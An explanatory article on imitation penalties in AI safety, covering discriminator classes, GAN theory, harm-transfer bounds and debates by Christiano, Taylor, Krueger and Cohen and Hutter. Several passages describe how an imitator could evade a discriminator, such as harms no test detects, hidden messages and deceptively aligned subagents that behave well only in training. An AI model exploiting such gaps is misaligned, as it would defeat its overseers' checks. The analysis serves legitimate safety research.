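# How discriminator strength limits imitation-based safety penalties

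## The scheme: penalising an AI when an evaluator can tell it from a human

An imitation penalty lowers an AI system's reward by an amount that grows as the system's outputs become easier to tell from a human's. AI safety researchers have discussed the idea since the mid-2010s, mostly as a way to get useful work from a capable system while keeping its behaviour close to what a person might have done.

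For example, an AI might answer questions from the public and earn reward when users rate its answers as helpful. A second system, the evaluator, receives a question and one answer, and predicts whether the answer came from the AI or from a person whom the trainers asked the same question. The AI loses reward when the evaluator correctly identifies an answer as the AI's. Over many rounds, training pushes the AI towards answers that users like and that also pass for human.

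The AI is the imitator and the evaluator is the discriminator. The standard of comparison is the human reference distribution, meaning the spread of answers that the chosen people would give to the same questions. People disagree, make mistakes and sometimes give up, so an imitator that always gave the most typical human answer would be quite easy to spot over time.

### The objective

Suppose the discriminator applies a test that labels each answer "machine" or "human". The test's distinguishing advantage is the fraction of AI answers it labels "machine" minus the fraction of human answers it labels "machine". For example, a test that labels 30% of the AI's answers and 10% of the human ones "machine" has an advantage of 0.2. If half the answers come from each source, a test with advantage *a* is right a fraction (1 + *a*)/2 of the time, or 60% in this example. A perfect test has advantage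 1. Coin-flipping has advantage 0, and so does labelling every answer "machine", even though that catches every AI answer.

Any given kind of discriminator can carry out some tests and not others. The set of tests within its reach is its discriminator class, T, and the largest advantage that any test in T achieves is the class distance. With that, the objective is:

J(π) = E[R(x, y)] − λ · d_T(π, h)

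Here x is a question and y is the AI's answer to it. The imitator's policy π gives the probability of each answer to each question, and h is the human reference distribution. R(x, y) is the task reward, such as the user's rating, and E[·] is its average over questions and answers. d_T(π, h) is the class distance between the AI's answers and the human ones. The trainers choose the penalty weight λ, which sets how much a given amount of detectability counts against the reward. When λ = 0, the objective includes only the task reward, and as λ grows, it approaches pure imitation.

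If T contains every possible test, however hard to compute, the class distance becomes the total variation distance. For a single question, this is half the sum, over all possible answers, of the absolute difference between the AI's and the human's probabilities of giving that answer. An invented example with three kinds of answer illustrates this.

| Kind of answer | Share of human answers | Share of AI answers | Best estimate that such an answer is human |
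|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and correct | 50% | 30% | 0.625 |
| "I don't know" | 40% | 40% | 0.5 |
| Confident and wrong | 10% | 30% | 0.25 |

The differences are 0.2, 0 and 0.2, so the total variation distance is 0.2. The rule "say 'machine' when the answer is confident and wrong" reaches it, and no other rule based on these three categories can do better. A discriminator that can detect tone but cannot check facts sees confident answers 60% of the time from both sources, so its class distance is zero. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, gives a starker example, in which a discriminator that can judge grammar but not content will train the imitator only to produce grammatical answers.

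The example also shows how λ works. Suppose users give 1 point to any confident answer and 0 to "I don't know", and the AI starts with the same mix of answers as humans. Shifting one percentage point of its answers from "I don't know" to confident bluffing raises the average reward by 0.01 and the total variation distance by 0.01, so the penalty grows by 0.01λ. The penalty outweighs the gain when λ is above 1, but when λ is below 1, training will push the AI to stop admitting ignorance at all. In general, under total variation distance, exact imitation is the best policy once λ exceeds the gap between the highest and lowest possible reward. No such threshold exists for the discriminator that cannot check facts. Swapping correct answers for wrong ones leaves its class distance at zero, so the AI receives no penalty at any λ and gains reward if users happen to prefer the wrong answers.

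### How a discriminator learns to discriminate

In practice nobody hands the trainers the best test in T. They have to find it, and the standard way of looking is the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced as a method for producing realistic data, chiefly images. Two neural networks train against each other. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. In the terms of the question-answering case, one round goes like this:

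1. The generator (the imitator) produces a batch of outputs.
2. The discriminator receives that batch along with an equal batch of human outputs, and assigns each item a probability of being human.
3. The trainers adjust the discriminator so that its probabilities move closer to the truth.
4. They then adjust the generator so that the discriminator assigns its outputs a higher probability of being human, and begin again.

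D(y) is the probability that the discriminator assigns to output y being human. Training the discriminator raises the average of log D(y) over human outputs plus the average of log(1 − D(y)) over AI outputs. Training the generator lowers this sum.

For a fixed generator the best discriminator has an exact formula. An output y contributes p_human(y) · log D(y) + p_AI(y) · log(1 − D(y)) to the total, where p_human(y) and p_AI(y) are the probabilities that a human and the AI would produce it. Setting the derivative to zero gives:

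D*(y) = p_human(y) / (p_human(y) + p_AI(y))

The last column of the table comes from this formula, which assumes that half the items come from each source. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) states this assumption explicitly. D* becomes a yes-or-no test if the evaluator answers "machine" whenever D* is below one half. The advantage of that test equals the total variation distance.

Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, against this ideal discriminator, the generator's loss equals a constant plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of the distance between two distributions, which is zero only when they coincide. The generator therefore does best by reproducing the data distribution exactly, at which point D* equals one half everywhere. The GAN loss and the total variation penalty weight small departures from this optimum differently, but both are minimised only when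 the two distributions are identical.

Computing D* requires both of the probabilities in it. A modern language model supplies p_AI(y), because it generates text by assigning probabilities to successive pieces of it. The human probability is harder to obtain, because it requires knowing how often the chosen people, faced with this question, would write exactly this paragraph, and the available sample of human answers almost never contains that paragraph. A real discriminator therefore has to generalise from samples, and it will sometimes be wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues also found it computationally prohibitive to train the discriminator to its optimum at every round, and expected that doing so on finite data would lead to overfitting. They instead alternated a few discriminator steps with each generator step, and used just one in their experiments. Their convergence proof assumes unlimited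 capacity and an optimal discriminator throughout. For the networks people actually train, they cited good performance in practice and acknowledged that theoretical guarantees were missing.

### What makes a discriminator strong

A discriminator can be "strong" in at least four senses, and it may be strong in one but not the others. All four are separate from λ, which increases the penalty for being detected without changing the chance of detection.

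Computing capacity is the most familiar source of discriminator strength. A larger network, or one with more time per answer, can carry out more tests, so T grows and the class distance rises or stays the same. Tests vary greatly in how much capacity they need. Checking a finished Sudoku takes almost none, even for a discriminator that could not have solved it, while checking a long proof or a piece of engineering may take more than writing a plausible fake.

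The discriminator's advantage also depends heavily on how many outputs it sees. In the table, one answer gives an advantage of at most 0.2. Suppose the discriminator instead receives 25 independent answers from the same source, and labels the source a machine if five or more are confident and wrong. It will apply that label about 91% of the time for the AI and about 10% of the time for humans, which is an advantage of roughly 0.81 against the same AI. A discriminator trained on few human answers will also have a less accurate model of how people answer.

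Access is what the discriminator can examine. With access only to outputs, it judges the answers it is given. With interaction, it can choose its questions and follow up on suspicious replies, which lets it probe situations that ordinary questions would never reach. It might also have access to the imitator's internals, meaning its weights and intermediate computations. It should use these only to help judge an answer whose origin is still hidden. For example, the weights let it calculate p_AI(y) for any answer y, which is one of the two terms in D*. If it could simply check whether the author had weights, it would identify the AI every time, and the imitator would learn nothing about its behaviour.

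If the discriminator is fixed when the imitator's training begins, the maximum over T in the objective covers only the tests that discriminator already applies. The imitator can pass those tests and still drift from human behaviour in other ways. Trainers update an adaptive discriminator on the imitator's latest outputs, as in a GAN, so that it learns to detect new differences. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that a generator trained too long against a stale discriminator may collapse into producing a few outputs over and over. A discriminator that is too strong early in training can also reject every sample so confidently that the generator gets almost no signal about how to improve. Goodfellow and colleagues eased that problem by changing the generator's objective to maximising log D, which has the same end point and gives a stronger signal at the start.

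### Where the scheme came from

The comparison is much older than GANs. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questioning. The discriminator in this prediction is an ordinary person who can question the machine only briefly and cannot inspect its internals. Turing proposed the game as a test of machine intelligence, and nothing in it trains the machine.

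The scheme's training method comes from GANs, which AI safety researchers adopted quickly. In September 2015 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano posted *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, which describes a game with three players. Hugh is a human overseer, Arthur is the AI, and Eva is a second AI that evaluates. Most of the time Arthur's action goes ahead. Occasionally, at random or because another system suspects an error, the process pauses for an audit, and Hugh works out his own action without seeing Arthur's. Eva then receives both actions and guesses which is which. If she is right, she scores 1 and Arthur scores −1, and if she is wrong, the scores are reversed. Because Arthur is trained to do well in an audit if one happens, a few audits can in principle govern many actions.

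Unusually, Hugh also tries to look like Arthur, as long as he still accomplishes the task. Christiano included this because producing human-like work may be far harder than recognising it, in which case Arthur would lose every round unless Hugh made himself easier to copy. The scheme still fails if the two share no way of doing the task. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, it cannot teach Arthur to move at all. Eva's judgements have to guide both Hugh and Arthur, and Hugh can use them only if he understands what she is reacting to. Christiano noted that experience with GANs already suggested that Eva and Arthur need to be roughly matched.

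Christiano's game has no R, so Arthur gets no direct reward for doing the task well. He learns to do it only because Hugh always succeeds, which lets Eva identify Arthur when he fails.

*Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, a short set of notes by Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares this kind of training with its main alternative. It uses the setup from the start of this section, with pairs of questions and answers, an imitator and a "distinguisher". Taylor saw an advantage in that failures can be detected. If people always solve their Sudokus and the imitator cannot, the distinguisher will find out by checking. The disadvantage she saw is that some important differences are hard to detect, such as a message hidden in a picture. The alternative, which she called retrodiction, has no discriminator. It scores the imitator by the probability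 the imitator assigned to the human's actual answer, much as developers train language models to predict text. This removes the hidden-message problem. But Taylor saw no guarantee that a behaviour that is easy to imitate is also easy to assign probabilities to, and one cannot tell from a poor score how much the imitator still has to improve.

The version closest to the objective above is *The AI That Pretends To Be Human*, written in 2016 by the LessWrong user Houshalter. One AI has to solve a problem and also convince a second AI, which runs "a sort of Turing test", that a human produced the solution. The solution only needs a better than even chance of being accepted by the human judge. Once it meets that threshold, the first AI puts its effort into seeming human. In the notation used here, this minimises the distance subject to a minimum R, whereas the penalty form trades R against the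 distance at the rate λ. Houshalter wanted the second AI to have more computing power than the first. It would also train only on correct human solutions, so that solving a hard problem would not by itself reveal that the solver was an AI. The reference could be what a person would produce after a year's work, rather than the work of an average or hurried human.

Houshalter compared the scheme to GANs. Christiano replied in the comments that the two were "literally the same thing" except for the requirement that the AI solve the task, which he would have dropped. If people sometimes succeed at the task, trainers can use the successful attempts as examples, and if people almost never succeed, he did not expect the technique to give a good result anyway. The λ form keeps the requirement, so the AI always has an incentive to depart from human behaviour in ways the discriminator does not detect.

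There are three views of these designs. Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that indistinguishability from humans is a real guarantee, at least against an AI that causes human extinction. Taylor and colleagues' example of the discriminator that knows only grammar suggests a narrower view, that the guarantee covers only what the discriminator can test. Christiano, in *Against mimicry*, questions human likeness as a target, because a machine that cannot match people exactly will differ from them in some way, and the instruction to imitate them does not determine how.

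## The case that being indistinguishable from humans keeps an AI safe

The view that indistinguishability is a real guarantee rests on a short argument about harm rates. Let H be a harm test, meaning a yes-or-no function that returns "yes" for harmful outputs. A discriminator could adopt H as its own rule and answer "machine" whenever H returns "yes". The distinguishing advantage of that rule is the AI's harm rate minus the human harm rate. If H belongs to the discriminator class T, its advantage cannot exceed the class distance. So if the class distance is at most ε:

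AI harm rate ≤ human harm rate + ε

If people give harmful answers to 1% of questions and ε is 0.04, the AI gives them to at most 5%. This step from a limit on detectability to a limit on harm is the transfer argument.

This approach's main attraction is that nobody has to write H down. Trainers who penalise harm directly must first define it, and the AI will exploit whatever the definition leaves out. With imitation, it is enough that some test in T coincides with H, and the same ε covers every such test, whether it concerns fraud, insults or instructions for making poison. Christiano argues similarly in *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning* that a system trained to fool a classifier ends up roughly as good as the human expert for every notion of "good" that the classifier can learn to distinguish. Cole Wyeth goes further in *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route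 to alignment*. Any AI that serves a person's values needs a detailed model of that person, and it must also care about what the model contains, which Wyeth thinks is surprisingly hard to arrange. An imitator only runs the model, so the second problem does not arise.

The bound extends to many outputs. If we replace a batch of n independent human outputs with AI outputs one at a time, each swap changes the chance that a given test labels the batch "machine" by at most ε, so after n swaps the advantage is at most nε. (For a limited class, T must also contain the single-output test obtained by holding the other n − 1 outputs fixed.) With the figures above, the chance of at least one harmful answer in ten is 9.6% for people and up to 40.1% for the AI. The difference is about 0.31, within the bound of 0.4. At 25 outputs the bound reaches 1 and gives no information.

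The inequality is beyond dispute, but whether its three premises hold is an empirical question. First, H has to lie within T, and the opposing view is largely about harms for which it does not. Second, the trainers' discriminator must come close to the best test in T, or the distance they measure will be smaller than the true one. Third, ε is an average over the training questions, so it applies in deployment only if the questions there are similar.

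### What the penalty buys

The transfer argument assumes a small class distance, and the imitation penalty is supposed to produce one. How small it gets follows from comparing the AI's best policy with a policy it could have chosen instead, namely exact imitation. An exact imitator has a class distance of zero, so it pays no penalty and scores the average human reward, R_h. The optimal policy must score at least as well:

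(its average reward) − λ · d_T ≥ R_h

No policy can earn more than the maximum reward, R_max. Substituting and rearranging gives:

d_T ≤ (R_max − R_h) / λ

Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, people earn 0.6 on average, and λ is 10. The class distance at the optimum is then at most 0.4/10 = 0.04, which is the ε in the example above. By the transfer argument, the AI's rate of any harm that T can test for is at most four percentage points above the human rate. A useful bound on a harm that people almost never cause requires a much larger λ.

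The bound holds even if R is a bad reward, because only the range of R matters. Users may reward flattery or confident errors, but an AI can gain at most 0.4 points by indulging them. At λ = 10, detectability above 0.04 would incur a penalty larger than that gain. Unlike the threshold for exact imitation under total variation distance, the bound holds for any class T, including the limited ones that real discriminators have.

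Training rarely reaches the optimum. If the AI's score falls short of the best possible by δ, the bound becomes (R_max − R_h + δ)/λ, so a shortfall of 0.1 raises the bound from 0.04 to 0.05. This increase is mild, and a larger λ reduces it if the shortfall does not grow along with λ.

The derivation also assumes that the AI could have imitated the human exactly, and the guarantee weakens more if this assumption fails. Suppose the closest imitation the AI can manage still has a class distance of 0.15 and earns 0.6. The comparison policy now incurs a penalty too, and the bound rises to 0.15 + 0.04 = 0.19. Raising λ to 100 lowers it only to 0.154. No penalty weight brings it below 0.15, so the transfer argument permits a harm rate 15 percentage points above the human one. The safety case therefore depends on the AI being capable enough to imitate people closely, and, unusually, greater capability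 strengthens the guarantee.

### Behaviour over many steps

An AI that books travel or maintains software takes a chain of actions, each of which changes the situation it faces next. Its outputs are no longer independent, so the nε bound does not apply as it stands. Adversarial imitation learning trains such agents against a discriminator, and *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) works out what that training guarantees.

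Imitation learning can be treated as a game between a learner and a discriminator. The learner chooses a policy, and the discriminator chooses a function that scores pairs of situations and actions, looking for the one whose average differs most between learner and expert. These averages are called moments. The goal is to bound the imitation gap, which is the expert's expected total reward minus the learner's, under a reward function that the learner never sees. If the discriminator's functions include the true reward, a learner that matches the expert's average on all of them must do equally well by that reward. This is the transfer argument with an unknown reward in place of the harm test.

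Their bounds depend on which functions the discriminator compares. A reward function scores a single step, while a value function scores an action by the total reward expected from that step onwards. In the table, L is the number of steps, ε is the average error per step that the best available function can still detect after training, and c is roughly the number of steps the expert would need to recover from any mistake. The bounds omit constant factors.

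| What the discriminator compares | What training requires | Worst-case imitation gap |
|---|---|---|
| Reward moments, on the learner's own runs | Running the learner in the real environment or an accurate simulator | εL |
| Value moments, on recorded expert runs | Only the recordings | εL² |
| Value moments, on the learner's own runs | Running the learner, and an expert who says what they would have done | εcL |

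The L² in the second row comes from compounding errors, which Swamy and colleagues illustrate with a cliff. An expert walks along the top for 100 steps and never falls. A learner that falls stays at the bottom and loses a point for every remaining step. Suppose the learner steps off at the very start with probability 0.1 and otherwise behaves perfectly. A discriminator that only compares actions in the expert's recorded situations measures an average error of 0.1/100 = 0.001, because the learner errs in only one of the 100 situations, and there only with probability 0.1. Yet when the learner acts for itself, it loses about 10 points on average. A discriminator that is given the learner's own runs would also count the time it spends at the bottom. For this discriminator to measure an average error of 0.001, the learner must fall with probability of only about 0.001, so its expected loss is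 about 0.1 points.

Whether errors compound also depends on whether the expert could recover from them. If a mistake takes one step to undo, c is 1 and the third row is as good as the first. At the cliff, as with any irreversible harm, nobody can recover, so c is as large as L and the third row is no better than the second. Swamy and colleagues show that in some problems of this kind the learner's errors must become ever rarer as the task gets longer, whichever moments the trainers match. The strong bound therefore requires trainers to run the imitator through long sequences of actions in an accurate simulator, where a fall does no damage, and let the discriminator examine what followed.

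Whole runs can also be easier to judge than single actions. Christiano observed in *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning* that a classifier may easily tell a winning sequence of moves in a board game from a losing one, yet be unable to tell a good move from a bad one. He suggested asking for a justification along with each move, to give the discriminator more information. But judging whole runs makes the search harder. With ten possible actions at each of ten steps, the learner may have to consider ten billion sequences, whereas matching actions one step at a time involves only a hundred choices.

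These bounds assume that the learner could reproduce the expert's policy and that the trainers know the expert's averages exactly. *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2022) drops the second assumption. With N demonstrations, the gap from matching reward moments can be as large as L/√N, again up to constant factors, even when the optimisation is perfect. Suppose an expert's correct action leads to either of two places with equal probability, but in the recorded runs it led to the second 60% of the time. A learner that tries to match the recordings may take a wrong action to reproduce the 60%. Copying the expert's action in each recorded situation avoids this error, but the gap can reach L²/N because the learner has nothing to copy in situations missing from the recordings. The paper's own method replays known expert actions in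 a simulator to smooth out such chance variations. This reduces the gap to the smaller of L^(3/2)/N and L/√N in the settings analysed. Under all three methods, the gap shrinks as human data accumulates.

In all of this work the environment restarts after each run. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, considered an imitator that gets only one run, in a world that never resets. It relies on caution rather than a discriminator. The imitator keeps a list of models of the human demonstrator, weights them by how well they have predicted so far, and uses only those whose weight is above a threshold. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. If one model gives each of two actions a probability of 0.5 and another gives them 0.3 and 0.7, the imitator takes the first with probability 0.3 and the second with probability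 0.5. It asks the human to choose with the remaining probability of 0.2. The imitator therefore never takes an action on its own if one of these models gives that action zero probability.

Cohen and colleagues proved that requests for help become rare over time, and that an event sufficiently unlikely under the demonstrator remains unlikely under the imitator. They wanted a result about very rare events because people keep the worst outcomes very rare. A rise from one in a billion to 1% should worry us far more than a rise from 1% to 2%, but both add about one percentage point, so an additive bound like ε barely distinguishes them.

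The theorem supports the principle better than it supports any actual system. With two possible actions, a starting weight of 0.1 on the true demonstrator and a threshold of 0.01, the bound for even a single step is below 1 only if the demonstrator's own probability of the event is below roughly 10^−345. The method did much better in a small simulation of a travel agency whose clients leave if the restaurant recommendations stop suiting them. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run and no client left. But the imitator's list of about half a million models included the demonstrator. The proof also requires the demonstrator to be on the list, which Cohen and colleagues concede is often infeasible for a real person.

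### Why a catastrophe would give the imitator away

Christiano applied the idea to the worst outcomes in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, where an evaluator, Eva, tries to distinguish the actions of an AI, Arthur, from those of a human, Hugh. Hugh would almost never take an action with catastrophic consequences. If Eva can recognise such consequences, she can treat them as a sign that Arthur took the action, so Arthur's only incentive in this respect is to avoid catastrophe.

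Suppose Hugh would take some disastrous action once in a billion audits and Arthur once in a thousand. Under the formula for the ideal discriminator, an evaluator that recognises the action would give it a one-in-a-million chance of being Hugh's, which is a strong signal. Eva judges proposed actions before they go ahead, so the system can also refuse any that she attributes to Arthur. This gives a second layer of protection after training.

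The safety argument relies heavily on two features of the game. The first is that there is no task reward, so no part of the system is searching for effective ways to change the world. Christiano thought this made a carefully engineered catastrophe much less likely. The penalty scheme loses some of that reassurance because it adds a task reward R, which a disaster might raise. The second feature is that Eva judges the action before it happens, so she has to foresee its consequences. She may not recognise an email that will lead to a ruined city, even though the ruined city itself would be easy to recognise. The argument therefore needs evidence that a discriminator can spot dangerous actions in advance, including when a capable imitator has reason to disguise them.

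One version of the argument tries to avoid the need for foresight by treating the whole world as the discriminator. *Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI* describes replacing one influential person with an AI that passes the strongest possible Turing test. If the world then turned out detectably different from how it would have with the person, the difference would identify the AI, which would therefore have failed the test. The same reasoning applies to each further replacement, until AIs hold every position of control and the world is still on the same course.

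This argument is valid if the imitator is perfect. If it isn't, the differences add up as they do in the nε bound, and after a thousand replacements at ε = 0.001 the bound rules out no outcome. Nobody can run the test either, because detecting a statistical difference in outcomes would require many copies of the world.

### Could an imitator end humanity?

Cohen and Hutter address existential risk most directly, arguing that no human has ever gained total control over humanity and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and then let everyone die would therefore imitate humans very poorly on both counts, but an advanced imitator should imitate them well. They conclude that the training target is safe, and that anyone who predicts disaster must defend every step of that prediction in detail.

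Matthew, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, agreed with Cohen and Hutter that imitation learning is probably safe but found the argument weak. He wrote that no human has seized total control because no human has been able to, which is little evidence of what people would do if they could. He would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people would take ten trillion dollars without others' consent. In his view, imitators are safe because they are unlikely to acquire such powers. Another participant replied that most people lose interest in more wealth well before ten trillion dollars. They added that people gain power gradually, so an imitator whose power grew suddenly would already be behaving unlike a human.

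Matthew is right about the first half of the argument. A discriminator compares the AI with people in the same situation, but there are no records of people with near-total power, so the human reference distribution for that situation is a guess. The second half is stronger because few people at any level of power want everyone dead, though it also requires extrapolating from people who never had the choice.

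Most of Cohen and Hutter's paper answers six arguments that an imitator might still be dangerous. The argument most relevant to a discriminator is deceptive alignment, from a 2019 paper by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger and colleagues. The trained network might contain a subagent, a part with its own goals, that imitates people faithfully during training to avoid being changed, then pursues those goals once the system is in use. A discriminator that examines only training outputs could not detect this subagent.

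Cohen and Hutter reply that the subagent would need beliefs that training gives it no reason to form, such as that it inhabits a computer on Earth and will persist after the next adjustment to the network. They add that the subagent would serve no purpose. To imitate well, the network must already contain a part that works out what a person would do, and during training the subagent only approves that part's answer. A constant "yes" would do the same job, so training should gradually put the subagent's parameters to better use. They admit that this argument is not conclusive, because the two parts could share parameters in some network designs. They also point out that Hubinger and colleagues' examples concern reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise reward. This supports the safety of pure imitation, but it does little to show that an AI trained on R minus a penalty is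 safe, because that AI is a reinforcement learner.

A related worry, which Cohen and Hutter trace to Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that good prediction requires deciding what to think about, and that the part of the system that decides has a goal it could serve by seizing resources. They answer that this part needs to understand only how its choices affect the computation it is directing, which ends when the prediction is made. A theory in which its choices also affect the outside world is more complicated and explains its past experience no better. Yudkowsky has also argued that a system able to simulate human planning must contain a planner. Cohen and Hutter respond that human planning is a bit lazy and falls far short of world conquest, and that a simulated plan has no effect unless something carries it out.

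The other arguments are about the imitator learning the wrong pattern from the data:

- The writer Gwern Branwen imagined an imitator that comes to believe it is continuing a story about a superintelligent AI, and acts out the plot. Cohen and Hutter answer that human authors do not know how to take over the world, so text that resembles theirs will not contain a plan that works.
- Christiano considered predictors that explain their data as a broadcast from distant intelligent beings, who could later slip in mistakes that serve their own ends. Cohen and Hutter object that those beings would have had to pick our world out of many, and an explanation that picks it out directly is simpler.
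- David Krueger suggested that "achieve X" is often a simpler rule than "achieve X as a person would", so an imitator might learn to pursue goals without human restraint. Their answer is that a system clever enough to take over the world should be able to tell human plans from optimal ones, since no person in the data ever took over the world just to make sure of finishing a task.

These replies make extinction by a pure imitator look unlikely, but they apply less well to the penalty scheme. Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with long-term planning agents trained to be as competent as possible, which they consider a serious danger. An AI trained on R − λd lies between the two and gets closer to the imitator as λ grows.

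In a related method, developers of language models often penalise a model for straying from a base policy trained to predict human text. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, found that such a penalty does not reliably control an advanced agent when the base policy is only a predictive model of a trusted policy. A discriminator trained on real human outputs compares the AI with people directly, though the comparison is only as good as what the discriminator has learned about them.

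### Krueger's doubt about the discriminator

Krueger's original concern, in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), was narrower than a takeover in the pursuit of perfection. People plan, so a flexible system trained to imitate them will probably learn to plan, but Krueger argued that we should not expect it to learn exactly the right planning process. For instance, a person might look only a few months ahead, while the system learns the same way of planning without that limit. He also listed counter-arguments, including that small imitation errors may be harmless, and said he was quite uncertain how much the problem mattered.

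In the comments on Krueger's post, Jessica Taylor proposed using a discriminator. If the person being imitated could violently take over the AI laboratory but does not, she argued, a discriminator need not be very capable to judge that this person probably would not do so in a new situation either, so it would catch an imitator that did. For subtler plans, she wanted a discriminator at least as capable as the imitator and with access to its internal states, reasoning that noticing a malicious plan should be no harder than devising it. She acknowledged that someone would still have to show that the discriminator's judgement is reliable in situations outside its training.

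Krueger replied that he thought it unrealistic to assume indistinguishable imitation with an idealised discriminator. It might be possible one day, and might be worth studying as theory, but he did not expect anyone to achieve it on a deadline. He was concerned with what would go wrong when people tried to build human imitators in the coming decades.

His reply does not refute the transfer argument, which requires only that T contain the relevant harm test and that training find it. A mediocre discriminator might be good enough to detect a plan for the armed takeover of a laboratory. For subtler plans, the safety case holds only if a discriminator with roughly the abilities Taylor described exists before the imitator can make such plans.

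## The case that the guarantee covers only what the discriminator can test

The imitation penalty reduces only the differences between AI and human outputs that some test in the discriminator class T detects. If the task reward favours a harm that no test in T detects, the AI can cause that harm at any frequency without a penalty. Taylor and colleagues give the extreme example of a discriminator that can test only grammar. Real discriminators miss far less, but the same reasoning applies to whatever they miss.

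Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *On the Discrimination-Generalization Trade-off in GANs*, treat a discriminator class as a set of scoring functions. The class distance is zero when every function has the same average over the generator's outputs as over the real data. A yes-or-no test is the special case in which the only scores are 0 and 1. What the penalty enforces therefore depends on which other averages these ones determine.

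### A discriminator that only counts words

Suppose the AI answers questions about household safety, and the discriminator has one test for each word in the dictionary. Each test scores an answer by the fraction of its words that match the test's word. If the class distance is zero, the AI uses every word exactly as often as people do.

| Property of the AI's answers | Does it have to match people? | Reason |
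|---|---|---|
| How often "bleach" appears | Yes | One test measures it directly |
| The combined frequency of 50 insults | Yes | It is the sum of 50 tests |
| Whether "bleach" and "ammonia" appear in the same answer | No | Each test looks at one word |
| "Drink the water, not the bleach" or "drink the bleach, not the water" | No | Both contain the same words |
| Whether the answer suits the question | No | No test reads the question |
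| How many different answers the AI gives | No | A handful of answers can have the right averages |

Mixing bleach with ammonia produces a toxic gas. Suppose 1% of human answers mention bleach, a different 1% mention ammonia, and none recommend combining them. An AI could recommend the mixture in 1% of its answers, mention neither chemical in the rest, and still use each word as often as people do. A discriminator that checks only how often each word appears would not penalize the AI, even though its rate of harmful answers would be 1% instead of zero.

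The insults are a milder case because the penalty still restrains them, although no single test covers them all. Zhang and colleagues show that if a harm score is a weighted sum of tests in T, its average can differ between the AI and people by at most the class distance times the sum of the absolute weights. With 50 insults and a class distance of 0.001, the combined frequency can be off by at most 0.05. A weaker bound applies when a weighted sum approximates the harm score. If the approximation is within 0.02 on every output, the absolute weights add up to 10 and the class distance is 0.004, the limit is 2 × 0.02 + 10 × 0.004 = 0.08. The guarantee therefore extends somewhat beyond T, but it weakens as a harm becomes harder to build from the available tests.

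Zhang and colleagues proved that a class distance of zero means the two distributions are identical whenever weighted sums of the tests can approximate every bounded continuous function. Single-neuron networks meet this condition because a weighted sum of them is a larger network. Word counts do not, because no weighted sum of them depends on word order. This result seems to imply that, in principle, even a tiny neural discriminator would enforce full human likeness.

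But the result concerns a distance of exactly zero, which training never reaches. For small positive distances, Zhang and colleagues' bound for single neurons weakens rapidly as outputs become more complex. Suppose 100 numbers describe each output, and the trainers want every gradually changing test, inside T or not, to differ by at most 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound guarantees this only when the class distance is below about 3 × 10^−52. The previous section's example, with λ = 10, allowed a class distance of 0.04.

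### Why trainers have to settle for a limited class

*Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) shows why trainers cannot avoid the problem of limited classes by penalising a distance that responds to every difference, such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence in the original GAN analysis. Trainers have only a sample from each distribution, and they need the distance between the samples to be close to the distance between the distributions.

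Their example uses points drawn from a bell curve in a space with many dimensions, scaled so that a typical point is about 1 away from the centre. Two separate samples are drawn from this same distribution, so the true distance between their sources is zero. Yet the samples have no point in common, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them takes its largest possible value, log 2. Adding a little random noise to every point barely lowers it. The Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other, is also well above zero. In so many dimensions, almost any two points are about 1.4 apart, and the Wasserstein distance between the samples is at least 1.1. More data does not help unless the sample size grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

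Total variation distance has the same problem with text. Two collections of a thousand paragraph-length human answers will probably have no paragraph in common, which makes the distance between them 1. A trainer who relied on that figure would conclude that human answers are perfectly distinguishable from other human answers.

The opposite error is also possible. A generator that only repeats its training data has nearly zero distance from that data, but its Jensen–Shannon and Wasserstein distances from the real distribution stay large.

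Class distance behaves much better. Arora and colleagues proved that for a discriminator with p adjustable parameters, the class distance measured on samples is within ε of the true one, with very high probability, once each sample contains at least

m ≈ p · log(p/ε) / ε²

outputs. This leaves out a constant factor, along with terms for the range of the scores and for how sharply they respond to the parameters. The number of dimensions does not appear.

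The proof works by counting tests. For one fixed test, the chance that its average over m outputs is off by more than about ε falls exponentially with ε²m. The parameters have infinitely many possible settings, but similar settings give similar scores, so a finite grid of discriminators can represent them all. The grid contains roughly (p/ε)^p discriminators, and the logarithm of that number is p · log(p/ε). Once ε²m is well above this logarithm, it is very unlikely that any discriminator on the grid has an average off by more than about ε.

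By a further corollary, trainers using an adaptive discriminator can reuse the same human sample in every round of training, and the estimate stays accurate as long as the logarithm of the number of rounds is no larger than p. They do need fresh outputs from the generator, but those are easy to produce.

### The price: a hundred million outputs can stand in for all of them

Class distance is easy to make small for the same reason that it is measurable. Suppose the trainers draw m human outputs at random, with m as above. Every test in T has nearly the same average on this sample as on the full human distribution. Now suppose an AI outputs only items from this sample, each with equal probability. No discriminator with p parameters can tell this AI from people with an advantage above ε.

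For a discriminator with a million parameters and ε = 0.1, p/ε² is 1,000,000/0.01, or 100 million outputs, ignoring constants and logarithms. A hundred-word answer with two reasonable choices at each word has about 10^30 versions, so the AI could omit almost all of them and the discriminator would detect almost no difference.

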